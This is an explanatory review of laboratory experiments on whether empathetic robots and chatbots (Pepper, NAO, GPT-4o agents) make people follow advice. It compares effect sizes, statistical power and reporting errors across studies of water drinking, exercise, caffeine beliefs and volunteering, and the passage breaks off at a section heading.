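# Empathetic AI advisers and human decisions: what the experiments show

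## What counts as an empathetic robot adviser and a changed decision

An empathetic robot adviser is a machine that recommends a choice to someone and expresses understanding of that person's feelings or concern about them. The person remains free to refuse. Engineers have proposed or built such advisers for exercise therapy, weight loss, tutoring and health counselling, where good advice often fails because people don't act on it. Researchers want to know whether people follow the advice more when the machine also seems to care.

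A robot advises a group of students to drink more water. Half hear only the advice, while the other half also hear that exam weeks are exhausting and that the robot hopes they are looking after themselves. The question is whether the second half drinks more. One laboratory has run nearly this experiment and measured how much participants drank, and others have tested the same idea with wrist exercises and coffee. Some of the conflict between their results is probably real, but some arises because researchers use "empathetic" and "persuasive" to mean different things.

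### How a machine expresses concern

Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, review three decades of work on robots and animated characters that respond to emotion. In the architecture they describe, the machine first detects a sign of emotion in a face, a voice or a sentence. Software then maps that sign to a response, which the machine expresses through speech, facial expression or gesture. They emphasize the mapping most, because choosing the right moment for a sad face is much harder than drawing one.

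Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, built a system to detect and respond to emotion for NAO, a small humanoid robot that interviewed university students about studying, sleep and caffeine. After each answer, the system transcribed the recording with a speech-to-text service, translated the transcript into English, and used a program to infer an emotion from the words. NAO then asked the next question in whichever of eight emotional versions matched that emotion, while its eyes changed colour (blue for sadness, yellow for joy). The team had generated these versions beforehand with ChatGPT 3.5. They had also tried generating them live, but this took more than ten seconds and often changed the meaning of the question.

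Each step in such a process can fail. Three people later labelled the students' emotions by hand, and the team discarded three interviews because NAO's readings matched these labels too poorly.

A hidden person can detect the participant's feelings instead. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues used this "Wizard of Oz" method in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots* with Pepper, a child-sized robot. An operator listened to each participant and triggered a fitting reply. Someone who felt bad about being there would hear, "I'm sorry to hear that, hopefully you will enjoy the session." A designer can also skip detection and assume the feeling. For example, a line about exam stress will suit most students during exam season.

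Researchers scripted NAO's and Pepper's lines in advance. A generative agent composes its words during the conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Lim and Yalçin say these models produce fluent, context-aware empathy but often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the older designs. That lack of control is a problem for experiments, because if the empathetic version of a generative agent also talks longer or gives better reasons, researchers can't tell whether empathy caused a change in people's decisions.

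Psychologists divide empathy into a cognitive kind, understanding what another person feels and why, and an affective kind, sharing or mirroring the feeling. A machine can imitate cognitive empathy by saying "You have three exams this week, so of course you forget to drink", or affective empathy by saying "Oh no, that sounds awful, I'm so sorry". Buracchio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people found a robot's affective statements more credible than its cognitive ones. Both kinds come in degrees, and *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) treats the degree as something a designer can adjust. The machine does not need to feel anything. Researchers usually measure perceived empathy, which is how far the person judges that the adviser understands and cares.

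An empathetic adviser expresses concern for the person, which is different from a robot seeking sympathy for itself, though people use the word empathy for both. Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024), in *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, showed 220 people online a shopping robot that was gradually breaking down and kept asking for help. The odds that a person would help through all 24 steps were about 3.3 times as high when the robot's lines were sad as when they were neutral. A robot can be designed to do both. The emotional version of NAO's script included remarks about the robot's own frustration, so a student who warmed to it may have felt understood or just sorry for it.

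### Persuasion, and three ways to measure it

The name "persuasive robotics" comes from *Persuasive Robotics*, a master's thesis at MIT (Siegel, 2009). Siegel had a humanoid robot ask visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston for donations, and varied its apparent gender, its distance from the visitor, whether it touched them and whether they could see its operator. Siegel did not vary the robot's empathy, but explained why a robot in health care or education would need to influence people, and treated the dangers of such influence as a reason to study it.

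Siegel describes persuasion as a conscious, intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, one that the person notices and can decline. It differs from coercion, which removes the choice, and from manipulation, which leaves the choice formally open but gets around the person's judgement. With a robot, the intention presumably belongs to whoever wrote its lines. A participant in an experiment with Pepper made this point in an interview. They knew somebody had programmed the robot, but its warmth still felt genuine to them, and the programmer's wish to make people comfortable was what mattered.

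*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) also distinguishes persuasion from conformity by whether the person perceives an attempt to change their mind. A student who learns that the robot answered "true" and switches to "true" without sensing such an attempt has conformed. If the robot argues for "true" and the student sees that it is trying to convince them, the switch counts as persuasion. Compliance is narrower than either, since it means acting on the advice, whatever the person thinks of it.

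An experimenter can look for an effect in how people rate the adviser, what they say they believe, or what they do. Buracchio and colleagues measured all three. Students rated the robot's empathy on a ten-item scale, and marked their agreement with six statements about sleep and caffeine before and after the conversation. As they left, someone offered them a drink and noted whether they took coffee, water, cola or a caffeine-free soda.

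An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Ana talks with the concerned version of the water robot and rates its warmth six out of seven. She already believed that water helps concentration, so her answer to that question doesn't change. She leaves her glass full because she had tea before she came. Ben meets the same robot and finds it creepy. He doesn't believe the claim about concentration, but he drinks two glasses because the water is in front of him and the robot keeps looking at him. A researcher using warmth ratings would count Ana as the success, although weighing the glasses would show that only Ben drank.

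Ratings of a robot are a poor substitute for watching what people do, because the two don't always match. Siegel expected that people would usually see a robot they obeyed as friendly, competent and trustworthy, and suggested using compliance to gauge how people see a robot. But when Pepper asked people to exercise, Winkle and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much exercise someone did and how likeable or credible they rated the robot. In the study of the failing shopping robot, the sad lines kept people helping for longer but did not raise the empathy they reported on a questionnaire. The credibility questionnaire may partly explain the Pepper result, since it was designed for judging human speakers and had not been validated for robots. Several of Pepper's participants found it odd to say whether a machine was honest.

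### Why concern might change a decision

The usual theory in this field is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo formalised in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" is the amount of careful thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. According to the model, people want correct opinions but can't examine everything they hear. When a matter is important to them and they are able to think about it, they weigh the arguments (the central route). When they lack the motivation or the ability, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness (the peripheral route). The two routes are the ends of a continuum. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that opinions formed by weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to counter-arguments.

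An advertising experiment from 1983 illustrates the difference. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed 160 students a magazine advertisement for an invented razor. It gave either strong arguments or silly ones (the razor "floats in water"), and pictured either well-liked sports stars or unknown citizens. Some students expected to choose a razor to take home afterwards, while the rest expected to choose toothpaste. In the toothpaste group, the stars raised the razor's average rating by about 1.1 points on a scale from −4 to +4. In the razor group, the stars made no reliable difference and the quality of the arguments mattered far more. The stars did not change how likely students in either group said they were to buy the razor, even though they had improved the toothpaste group's opinion of it.

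Concern can work as the same sort of cue. In this model, a speaker's credibility depends partly on goodwill, meaning whether the speaker seems to have the listener's interests at heart, and liking the speaker is a separate cue. Winkle and colleagues chose wrist exercises because they expected people to have little interest in them, and cues should matter most when interest is low. A student with no strong views about water is in a similar position. The model gives more reason to doubt that a change would last into the next week, when the robot is no longer there.

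But in the model, a feature of a message can do more than act as a cue. Concern could also change how people think about the arguments. Someone who feels understood may be less defensive and put less effort into composing objections. They may also listen more closely, which makes the advice more persuasive only if the arguments are good. The students who cared about razors liked the product with silly arguments least of all. An empathetic remark can also contain a reason to follow the advice. "You said you get headaches in the afternoon, so try a glass at lunch" shows attention to the person and strengthens the case for the advice.

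*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes two alternatives to the model. In the heuristic-systematic model, careful and shallow processing can happen at the same time. The unimodel replaces the two routes with a single process in which people judge any information, whether cue or argument, by its relevance. Research on robots can't yet show much about which model is right, because it has mostly studied cues. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 54 studies of robot persuasion, only one of which dealt even partly with structured argument.

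### Why it might not

The simplest reason to doubt that an adviser's empathy changes decisions is that concern usually gives people no new reason to act. A student who knows about dehydration but still doesn't drink enough water may appreciate the sympathy without drinking more.

There is good evidence for something like this among humans. In *Listen for a change?*, a field experiment, trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. They measured outcomes straight away and again five weeks later, and found that the story reduced prejudice and changed policy views. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and led them to think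 more about the conversation, both supposed mechanisms of persuasion, but it did not make the story any more persuasive. Listening is not identical to expressing concern, and many people have firm views on immigration, so the result may not carry over to a decision about a glass of water.

A robot's concern can also seem fake. Lim and Yalçin imagine a robot saying it is sorry about someone's bad day, and the person asking whether it really feels sorry. They note that faking emotion can look manipulative among humans. Emotion can seem out of place even when it sounds sincere. People who played a competitive game against an animated character named MAX found it strange when MAX cheered at their victories. It is less clear how much seeming fake affects compliance. In Winkle and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people who heard Pepper express goodwill, or claim to share their preferences,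 judged the behaviour not very genuine or not genuine at all, but these judgements did not correlate with how much exercise they did.

### What makes the comparison fair

To test whether a robot's concern changes people's decisions, researchers randomly assign them to the empathetic or the neutral robot. Thirstier students, or students who love robots, then tend to be spread evenly across both groups, so the robot's manner is the only systematic difference between the groups.

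Small departures from this are common. Winkle and colleagues deliberately placed seven men in the goodwill group to even out the numbers of men and women. More worryingly, Buracchio and colleagues dropped eight of the 27 interviews with the empathetic robot and none of the 15 with the neutral one. Five of the eight had technical faults, but in the other three the robot had misread the student, and its empathy was least likely to work on those students.

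The common measure of effect size, or how big a difference is, is d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People did an average of 24.9 wrist turns for the Pepper that showed goodwill and 15.1 for the neutral one. Individuals varied by about 8.3 within each group, so d is 9.8 divided by 8.3, or about 1.2. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

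Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Frederiksen and colleagues calculated that they needed 159 people to reach that level with three groups and a medium-sized effect, and they had 220. A study with two groups needs about 64 people in each to have 80% power to detect a medium effect. Buracchio and colleagues had 19 and 15 left to analyse, which gave them slightly less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If a study this small finds no effect, one may still exist. If it does find one, the reported effect tends to be too big, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small sample.

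## Experiments that compare an empathetic robot with a neutral one

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies in which a social robot tried to get people to exercise, drink water, take their medicine or otherwise look after their health. The robot showed some form of empathy in five of them. In two of those five, researchers compared a robot that asked about people's feelings with one that didn't, and both times people did more of what the empathetic robot suggested. Two other teams published comparisons in 2025, one using advice about sleep and caffeine and the other a request to volunteer. Neither found a reliable effect on people's decisions.

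All four experiments are small. The neutral robot was also more neutral in some than in others, which may explain more of the disagreement between their results than anything the empathetic robot did.

### Drinking more water and doing more exercise

Rosalyn Langedijk and Jaap Ham ran the water experiment and published it as *More than advice* (2021). Students and university staff each had one conversation about health with a Socibot Mini, a social robot from Engineered Arts. The robot gave advice such as "It would be a good idea to drink some water now" and explained that water was "crucial for blood and bones". One group heard only the advice. Another group also heard empathic signals, which Xu and colleagues classify as questions about how the person was feeling. With the remaining group, the robot referred to something from earlier in the conversation. The researchers observed how much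 water people drank from their cups.

People drank significantly more when the robot added empathy, and also when it added references to the conversation, than when it only gave advice. Langedijk and Ham's abstract doesn't report the amounts, so the difference could be small or large.

How much water people drink is a good measure because they can drink without first deciding whether a machine can be sincere. But a robot that asks questions gets people talking, and people who talk for longer get thirstier and spend more time next to the water. Experimenters therefore have to match the conversations for length before attributing a difference in drinking to empathy. The participants, a mix of students and staff, were a little more varied than the all-student groups common in this research, although they all worked or studied at a university and had agreed to talk to a robot.

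The success of the robot's memory is harder to interpret. A remark such as "You mentioned that you had lectures all morning" contains no sympathy, but many people would take it as a sign that the robot had listened to them, and feeling listened to is a good part of feeling cared for. If so, Langedijk and Ham may have tested two versions of the same thing. Or both additions may have worked because they showed that the robot was paying attention to this particular person, and the concern itself may have contributed nothing.

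Fischer, Jensen and Zitzmann (2021), in *In the same boat*, tested something close to attention without sympathy. Eighty people took advice from a robot that showed it shared their situation. It followed their faces, gave feedback as they acted, commented on the surroundings, referred back to their conversation, and gestured towards a glass of water while suggesting a drink. None of these behaviours required it to express concern. People complied more when the robot referred to the shared situation in words and gestures. Some of the effect could come simply from pointing at the glass, which reminds people that it is there.

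Winkle and colleagues published every line that Pepper spoke before the wrist exercise, so readers can see exactly what they compared. They used data from 90 adults in Bristol, 58 of them under 35. Each version of Pepper asked three questions and talked for about the same time, which avoids the problem of one version having longer conversations. Only the small talk before the exercise differed, while the instructions and encouragement during it were identical.

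The neutral Pepper gave its height and weight, remarked on Bristol's cyclists and the hot summer, and asked how the person had travelled and what the weather was like. The Pepper that showed goodwill said it was "looking forward to working together". It asked how people felt about being there and about working with a robot, and whether they enjoyed exercise. The hidden operator picked a reply to suit a positive, negative or neutral answer. The robot told people who disliked exercise that this one was "quite easy though so hopefully won't be too bad".

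Winkle and colleagues also tried two versions of the robot that expressed no concern. One asked about exercise preferences, such as whether the participant liked to exercise indoors or outdoors, and each time claimed to have chosen the same answer. The other presented itself as an expert programmed by physiotherapists and recited facts about tennis elbow.

People then turned their wrists for as long as they liked, up to a limit of 30 turns.

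| Pepper's small talk | People | Average wrist turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 15.1 |
| Expertise | 20 | 19.5 |
| Goodwill | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similar preferences | 20 | 25.3 |

Allowing for chance, the true difference between the goodwill and neutral groups could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 turns, or a d of roughly 0.6 to 1.8. Even 5 extra turns would be useful to a physiotherapist. The limit of 30 turns may have hidden part of the difference, because the goodwill group averaged nearly 25, which suggests that many people in it reached the limit and might have continued.

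However, in the goodwill script the robot said that the session would be fun and the exercise easy, while the neutral script didn't mention exercise. People who expect an easy task may do more of it whether or not they feel cared for. Winkle and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the expert script, which also discussed the exercise, but it applies to the goodwill and similarity scripts too. Talking about the exercise is probably not enough by itself to make people do more of it. The expert script was almost entirely about the exercise and its medical purpose, yet people who heard it did only 4.4 more turns than the neutral group, a difference that chance could explain. But this evidence is weak, because the expert group did not differ reliably from the goodwill group either.

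The hidden operator is another possible source of bias. The operator chose Pepper's sympathetic replies, counted the wrist turns and followed the protocol for deciding when someone had stopped, so they knew which robot each participant had met. Waiting a second longer before having the friendly Pepper ask "do you want to finish?" would have added turns to that group. There is no sign that this happened, and an extra second would hardly account for ten turns, but a motion sensor would have removed the doubt.

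It is also unclear whether people perceived the goodwill, because they did not rate the goodwill version of Pepper as reliably more caring than the others. The questionnaire may be to blame. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far answers to related questions agree, was −0.02 for the goodwill questions, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. People who said that Pepper cared about them were apparently no more likely to call it understanding. Winkle and colleagues also suggest that the encouragement during the exercise, which everyone heard, could have affected the ratings more than the small talk did.

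They describe an earlier pilot study by Gockley and Matarić with different results. A mobile robot encouraged people to do exercises from stroke rehabilitation, and the researchers varied how engaged it seemed. This made no significant difference to how people rated the robot or how much they exercised. But people who saw the robot as more engaged exercised more, whichever version they had met. This could mean that perceived attention motivates people, or equally that people who enjoy the exercises rate the robot more generously.

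Pepper's claim to share people's preferences increased exercise as much as its goodwill did. The Socibot's memory, along with its empathy, increased drinking. So there is decent evidence that an empathetic robot can get people to comply more than one that shows no interest in them, but much less evidence that empathy works better than other ways of showing interest.

### Noticing the empathy and deciding as before

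Buracchio and colleagues had NAO try to convince 42 students that about eight hours of sleep and a moderate amount of coffee help academic performance, while too little sleep and too much caffeine harm it. The students were aged 19 to 40, and about three quarters were women. They talked with NAO, which presented itself as a fellow student, for 15 to 20 minutes. Both the empathetic and the neutral version cited research, including a 2007 study of caffeine among American students.

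The neutral version asked questions such as "How do you feel when you sleep less than usual?" with its eye lights off. The empathetic version reworded the same questions to match the student's mood, but some of its lines also expressed opinions. For example, NAO said that "the idea of consuming caffeine seems really disgusting to me", which goes beyond empathy and is a fairly direct argument against coffee.

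The students noticed the difference, giving the empathetic NAO an average score of 29.1 on the questions about whether it responded to their emotions, and the neutral version 22.3. The effect size (d) was about 1.2, as large as the effect of Pepper's goodwill on wrist turns. The empathetic version also scored higher for understanding and trust, at 19.4 compared with 15.5. Students also thought the empathetic NAO had more emotions and more knowledge.

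Their beliefs changed little. Agreement with the statements about sleep did not change significantly in either group. In the empathetic group, agreement that moderate caffeine consumption can improve performance rose from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Buracchio and colleagues call this increase significant, but they report a p-value of 0.158, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The t statistic they report, 0.49, would correspond to a p-value of about 0.6. With either p-value, the increase is not evidence of persuasion.

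Several other p-values in the paper also don't match their test statistics, but the main finding about perceived empathy is sound. The printed t of 3.43 for emotional responsiveness gives a p-value of about 0.002, and recalculating from the averages gives nearly the same value. The p-value for understanding and trust rises to about 0.02, so that result is weaker than printed but still statistically significant.

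Buracchio and colleagues found no significant difference in the drinks students chose at the end, although the percentages seem to favour the neutral robot. About 54% of the empathetic robot's group chose something with caffeine, against 27% of the neutral group. Only 20% of the empathetic group said they had avoided coffee because of the conversation, compared with 47% of the neutral group. With groups this small, a few students can change the percentages a lot. The 54% figure is also odd, because the paper prints it as 54.33%, and no whole number of students out of 19, or out of the original 27, gives that percentage.

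But even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. NAO had told the students that two to four cups of coffee a day were fine, so accepting a coffee went against the advice only if a student had already drunk at least four that day. Without knowing how much each student had drunk, a researcher can't tell from the choice of drink who complied. Buracchio and colleagues seem to have had doubts too, because they list the lack of data on actual behaviour among the study's limitations.

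One result favours the empathetic robot. When the researchers asked students at the end whether they would change how they studied, eight of the 27 who had met the empathetic NAO said yes, and none of the 15 who had met the neutral one did. (The 27 include the students whose interviews the team dropped from its main analysis.) The researchers did not test this difference statistically, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is the study's best evidence that empathy persuaded anyone, but it is weak because it is one of dozens of comparisons. The students may also have said yes to be encouraging after a pleasant chat, and nobody checked whether the eight studied differently afterwards.

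Students' replies during the conversation suggest that empathy can also draw attention away from the advice. Three people rated how emotional each reply was. The groups did not differ reliably overall, but the empathetic group's replies were more emotional at the two points where NAO presented its research on caffeine and sleep. After the recommendation to sleep seven to nine hours, one student in the neutral group answered, "Yes, I agree with you." A student in the empathetic group talked about how reassuring it was to share anxiety with someone else. That was a sensible reply, because NAO had just asked whether they felt relieved, but it didn't mention sleep. The ratings need some caution because the paper reports averages of 0.5 and 0.8 for the neutral group, below the scale's minimum of 1.

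### A request to help someone else

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, used a generative agent instead of a script. Sixty people aged 18 to 45, 48 of them men, read a news article about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles. The psychologist Batson devised her story for experiments on empathy. Participants then discussed her with either the robot Pepper or a voice chatbot on a laptop, both of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate replies. The agent mentioned a fundraiser for Katie and discussed whether participants would help by stuffing envelopes. Afterwards, participants said how many hours they would volunteer.

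GPT-4o was prompted either to be empathetic or to stay neutral. Combining the two tones with two kinds of agent gave four groups of 15.

People offered an average of 3.4 hours after talking to the empathetic Pepper and 4.0 after talking to the neutral one. The chatbot showed the opposite pattern, with 4.6 hours for the empathetic version and 3.0 for the neutral one. Across the robot and the chatbot combined, people offered half an hour more after talking to an empathetic version (4.0 hours against 3.5). Individual offers varied by nearly three hours, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The published statistical test contains an error, because its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, fit 30 people rather than 60. A new calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference is still not statistically significant.

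The more serious problem is that participants did not perceive the empathetic agents as more empathetic, so the experiment can't show whether empathy makes a difference. The neutral versions scored very slightly higher on average for perceived empathy, with 25.7 against 25.3 for the Pepper robots and 24.8 against 24.1 for the chatbots. Darwesh and colleagues suggest that the empathetic cues may have been too subtle. GPT-4o may also have sounded sympathetic whatever its prompt, because the conversation was about a young woman's misfortunes.

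Some participants were also annoyed when the agent repeated questions or returned to the same points, and GPT-4o made up websites and places when people asked it something unexpected. These faults would have bothered people whichever tone the agent used, and may have hidden a small difference between the two tones.

Darwesh and colleagues also asked a somewhat different question from the other researchers, which was whether an agent's empathy would spread to a third person. Their participants had no problem of their own for the agent to be concerned about and nothing to gain from its suggestion, unlike a student who hears that a robot is worried about them and that a glass of water would help. Participants also only stated on a questionnaire how many hours they would give. Katie doesn't exist, so nobody had to do any work for her, such as stuffing envelopes.

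### What experiments of this size can rule out

The smallest effect that an experiment with two groups can detect with 80% power is roughly

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. The square root describes how much the gap between two averages jumps around by chance, in units of the spread between individuals. A gap has to be 1.96 times that size to count as significant at the usual 5% level. But if the true effect sat exactly on this line, half of all experiments would fall short of it. Adding 0.84 moves the true effect far enough above the line for 80% of experiments to clear it.

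With groups of 27 and 15 students who met NAO, Buracchio and colleagues could reliably detect only a very large effect, a d of about 0.90 or more (2.8 × √(1/27 + 1/15)). After exclusions left 19 and 15 students, that minimum rose to 0.97. For Darwesh and colleagues, the minimum was 0.72 with 30 people for each tone, and 1.02 for Pepper alone, with 15 for each tone. The exact values for small groups are a little higher. If empathy has a medium effect of 0.5, a study with 30 people in each group will miss it slightly more than half the time.

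Darwesh and colleagues found a half-hour effect of the empathetic tone (d of about 0.2), which was not statistically significant. Their data are compatible with a d anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. That range includes a small harm and a moderate benefit, but not an effect as large as the one Winkle and colleagues found with Pepper.

So chance variation in small samples probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The range for Pepper's goodwill starts at about 0.6 and the range for GPT-4o's empathetic tone ends at about 0.7, so they barely overlap. If the two teams had been measuring the same effect, a gap this wide would arise by chance only a little more than once in a hundred times. The small samples may well have inflated the positive results, and correcting for that would narrow the gap. Even so, it is more likely that the teams were measuring different things.

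To rule out a smaller effect, researchers would need a much larger experiment, with about 175 people in each group to reliably detect a d of 0.3. An experiment of that size is fairly easy to run with an online chatbot, but with a robot it would take 350 laboratory sessions, which helps explain why robot studies stay small.

### Why the results differ

The comparison robots differed a great deal, as did the decisions that people faced.

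| Experiment | What the neutral robot or chatbot did | What people decided | Effect of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langedijk and Ham | Gave health advice only | How much water to drink | Drank more |
| Winkle and colleagues | Talked about itself, cycling and the weather | How many wrist turns to do | Did more |
| Buracchio and colleagues | Asked about study habits and mood | What to believe about sleep and caffeine, and which drink to take | No reliable effect |
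| Darwesh and colleagues | Discussed Katie Banks, and seemed as empathetic as the other version | How many hours to offer | No reliable effect |

In nine of the thirteen lines of its script, the neutral NAO asked students about their mood or feelings, including whether they had been worried before their last exam, how extra caffeine affected their mood, and whether studying at night made them feel confident or tired. Xu and colleagues count asking about feelings as a way for a robot to show empathy, and it was most of what Pepper did in the goodwill condition. By that standard, both versions of NAO were empathetic, and Buracchio and colleagues tested whether emotional wording and coloured eyes add anything to a robot that already asks how people are. Perhaps they add nothing, but asking could still have a large effect.

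This would explain all four results. A robot that took an interest in people increased compliance compared with one that took none, but when both robots took some interest, or seemed to, more of it made no detectable difference. The explanation is post hoc, though, and with only four experiments it is easy to find a pattern that fits. The students also rated the emotional NAO as far more empathetic than the neutral one, and if perceived empathy made people comply, a gap that large should have affected compliance. Either the first bit of interest produces nearly all the effect, or people respond to some feature of these conversations that empathy questionnaires don't measure. The lack of any correlation between people's ratings of Pepper and the exercise they did points towards the second possibility.

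It probably also matters that the two positive experiments measured small physical acts during a session with the robot. Drinking some water or turning a wrist a few more times takes almost no effort. It is awkward to stop exercising in front of someone who has just been kind, and some people seem to feel this with Pepper. They can be polite in this way without changing their minds about anything. The students who had met NAO gave their opinions on an online questionnaire after the conversation, and an experimenter offered them the drink as they were leaving, so politeness towards the robot gave them no reason to agree that sleep matters or to turn down a coffee.

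If this is right, the extra wrist turns don't show that Pepper's concern convinced anyone that the exercise was worthwhile, and the effect could disappear once the robot is gone. That would matter a lot for a patient who has to exercise alone at home for two weeks. Winkle and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the strategies would keep working over repeated sessions. These experiments don't show how much of the effect is politeness, because the teams that measured immediate behaviour used different robots, topics and scripts from the team that measured beliefs. An experimenter could learn more by leaving water in the next room, or by asking people a week later whether they had done the exercise again.

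Few students probably disagreed to begin with that fatigue can harm academic performance, and someone who already marks 6 or 7 out of 7 can't be persuaded much further. This could explain why answers to the sleep statements didn't move, but it doesn't explain the caffeine result. The empathetic group began at 2.9 on the statement about moderate consumption, so they could have moved up by about four points. The volunteers for Katie also had room to offer more time, since most offered between two and four hours and some offered eight to ten.

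Pepper had an easier task, which may partly explain why its fixed sympathetic lines worked when NAO's emotion detector and GPT-4o's improvised replies did not. Pepper's operator, who could understand what people meant, only had to sort their answers into positive, negative and neutral. NAO's software had to recognise emotions from a translated transcript and choose among eight wordings. A system like that will sometimes answer worry with cheerfulness, and earlier researchers found that emotional responses that don't fit the situation can worsen people's attitude to a robot.

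Yet the two adaptive systems failed at different stages. People didn't notice GPT-4o's empathy, so they couldn't act on it. Students felt NAO's empathy strongly, at least in the interviews the team kept, but still didn't change their beliefs. Better emotion detection, or at least a prompt that produced two clearly different agents, might have helped Darwesh and colleagues, but it is hard to see how either would have changed the beliefs of students who already felt that NAO understood them.

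## What robots achieve with other kinds of influence

Robots have changed people's decisions by patting their hands, pleading, arguing and nagging, usually without mentioning the person's feelings. We need to compare sympathy with these other methods to judge whether ten extra wrist turns is a large effect. If most people will do something simply because a robot tells them to, empathy can't increase compliance much.

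### A pat on the hand

Touch is probably the closest of these methods to empathy, since people comfort each other by patting hands. In *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021), NAO played a student counsellor and talked with 48 students about their studies. To keep the students' hands within reach, the researchers told them that a wristband would measure their stress and that they had to rest a hand on a box. With half the students, NAO leaned forward at four points in the conversation and patted the back of the hand three times. With the other half, it made the same movement slightly higher, without touching them.

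During the third pat, NAO mentioned a popular course in Business English and asked whether the student was interested. Among students who gave a clear answer, 17 of the 21 NAO had touched said yes (81%), compared with 10 of the 21 it had not touched (48%). The paper instead reports each group's share of all the yes answers, 63% and 37%. The difference between the groups is about 0.85 on the d scale, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 1.6.

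This result is fragile. Hoffmann and Krämer report a p-value of 0.02, but Fisher's exact test gives 0.05, or 0.08 if the six students who said "maybe" count as not agreeing. The compliance was also mild. Students told a robot in person that a course interested them, and nobody checked whether they enrolled.

The effect on mood was weaker. Students who were touched said they felt better during the conversation (4.1 against 3.7 on a five-point scale) and had fewer negative feelings afterwards, but not more positive ones. Both differences are significant only on one-tailed tests, which detect only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.06.

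The pats may have increased compliance without making students feel cared for. Students who were patted found the robot only slightly more affectionate than other students did, a difference that chance could explain, and they felt no closer to it and rated it no warmer. Some took the pat as an attempt to calm or encourage them, but others thought NAO was emphasising its words, and one was afraid at first that it had broken. Patted students also smiled or laughed about twice as often, and people who are laughing may agree more readily to a harmless question. The pats may therefore have worked by getting students' attention or amusing them.

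Hoffmann and Krämer also left out one woman who strongly disliked being touched and rated the robot badly. Excluding her is defensible in a small experiment, but a real counselling robot would meet people like her. Hoffmann and Krämer cite an earlier experiment in which a robot touched people's shoulders during a frightening film and then asked them for a donation. The touch made no difference.

### Asking as a favour to the robot

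In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, engineers at the University of Toronto, compared ten ways a robot can try to persuade people. Two rival robots each suggested how many jelly beans were in a jar, and 200 people then wrote down their own estimates. The university's engineering faculty published some of the robots' lines, which ranged from a polite request to telling people they would be idiots to ignore the robot's guess.

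An emotional approach narrowly beat the logical one that Saunderson had expected to win. In the logical approach, the robot said that its computer vision system could detect the number of beans in the jar, and it pointed at the jar as if counting. In the emotional one, it clutched its hands to its chest and said, "It would make me happy if you used my guess". Saunderson noticed people responding with "oohs" and "awws" and remarking on how cute it was.

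Like the failing shopping robot in Frederiksen and colleagues' experiment, the robot asked for sympathy but expressed none for the participant, so this isn't evidence for empathetic advisers.

A robot's happiness has nothing to do with how many beans are in a jar, so appealing to it gives people as much reason to accept a wild guess as a good one. A robot can also express concern for the listener while giving bad advice, but that concern usually includes a claim the listener can check. Someone who hears "You've been talking all day, so you must be thirsty" knows whether it is true.

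The experiment also didn't really compare feeling with reasoning. Nobody could inspect the robot's vision system, so the "logical" line was mostly an appeal to the robot's expertise. In the elaboration likelihood model, both lines were peripheral cues, and they concerned a question that few people care about. The study was also exploratory. Even if every participant heard two of the ten strategies, only about 40 people heard each one, which is too few to tell whether the top strategy was better than a close second.

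### Peers and authorities

Advisers differ in status as well as in what they say. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Saunderson and Nejat had Pepper give 32 people hints on simple tasks such as recalling items in a sequence. For some participants, Pepper was the experimenter in charge, while for others Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper was a helper. Everyone did the tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it taking money away for wrong ones.

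Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter, and more persuasive with rewards than with penalties. In U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by one. Resistance seemed strongest among men. Still, by the end, most people under the authoritative Pepper were changing their answers to follow its hints, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* With 32 people split between two roles, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference (a d of about 1), so the size of the helper's advantage is uncertain.

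People find it easier to ignore a robot's orders outside a laboratory. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* describes an earlier study in which a robot scolded people for using their phones while walking, and many ignored it.

In experiments on empathy, adding sympathy may also lower the robot's status, because a sympathetic robot tends to sound like an equal. Buracchio and colleagues avoided this by having both the empathetic and the neutral NAO introduce themselves as fellow students. But if a friendly equal is already fairly persuasive, their neutral robot had that advantage too, which left less for the emotional wording to add.

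### Argument and confidence

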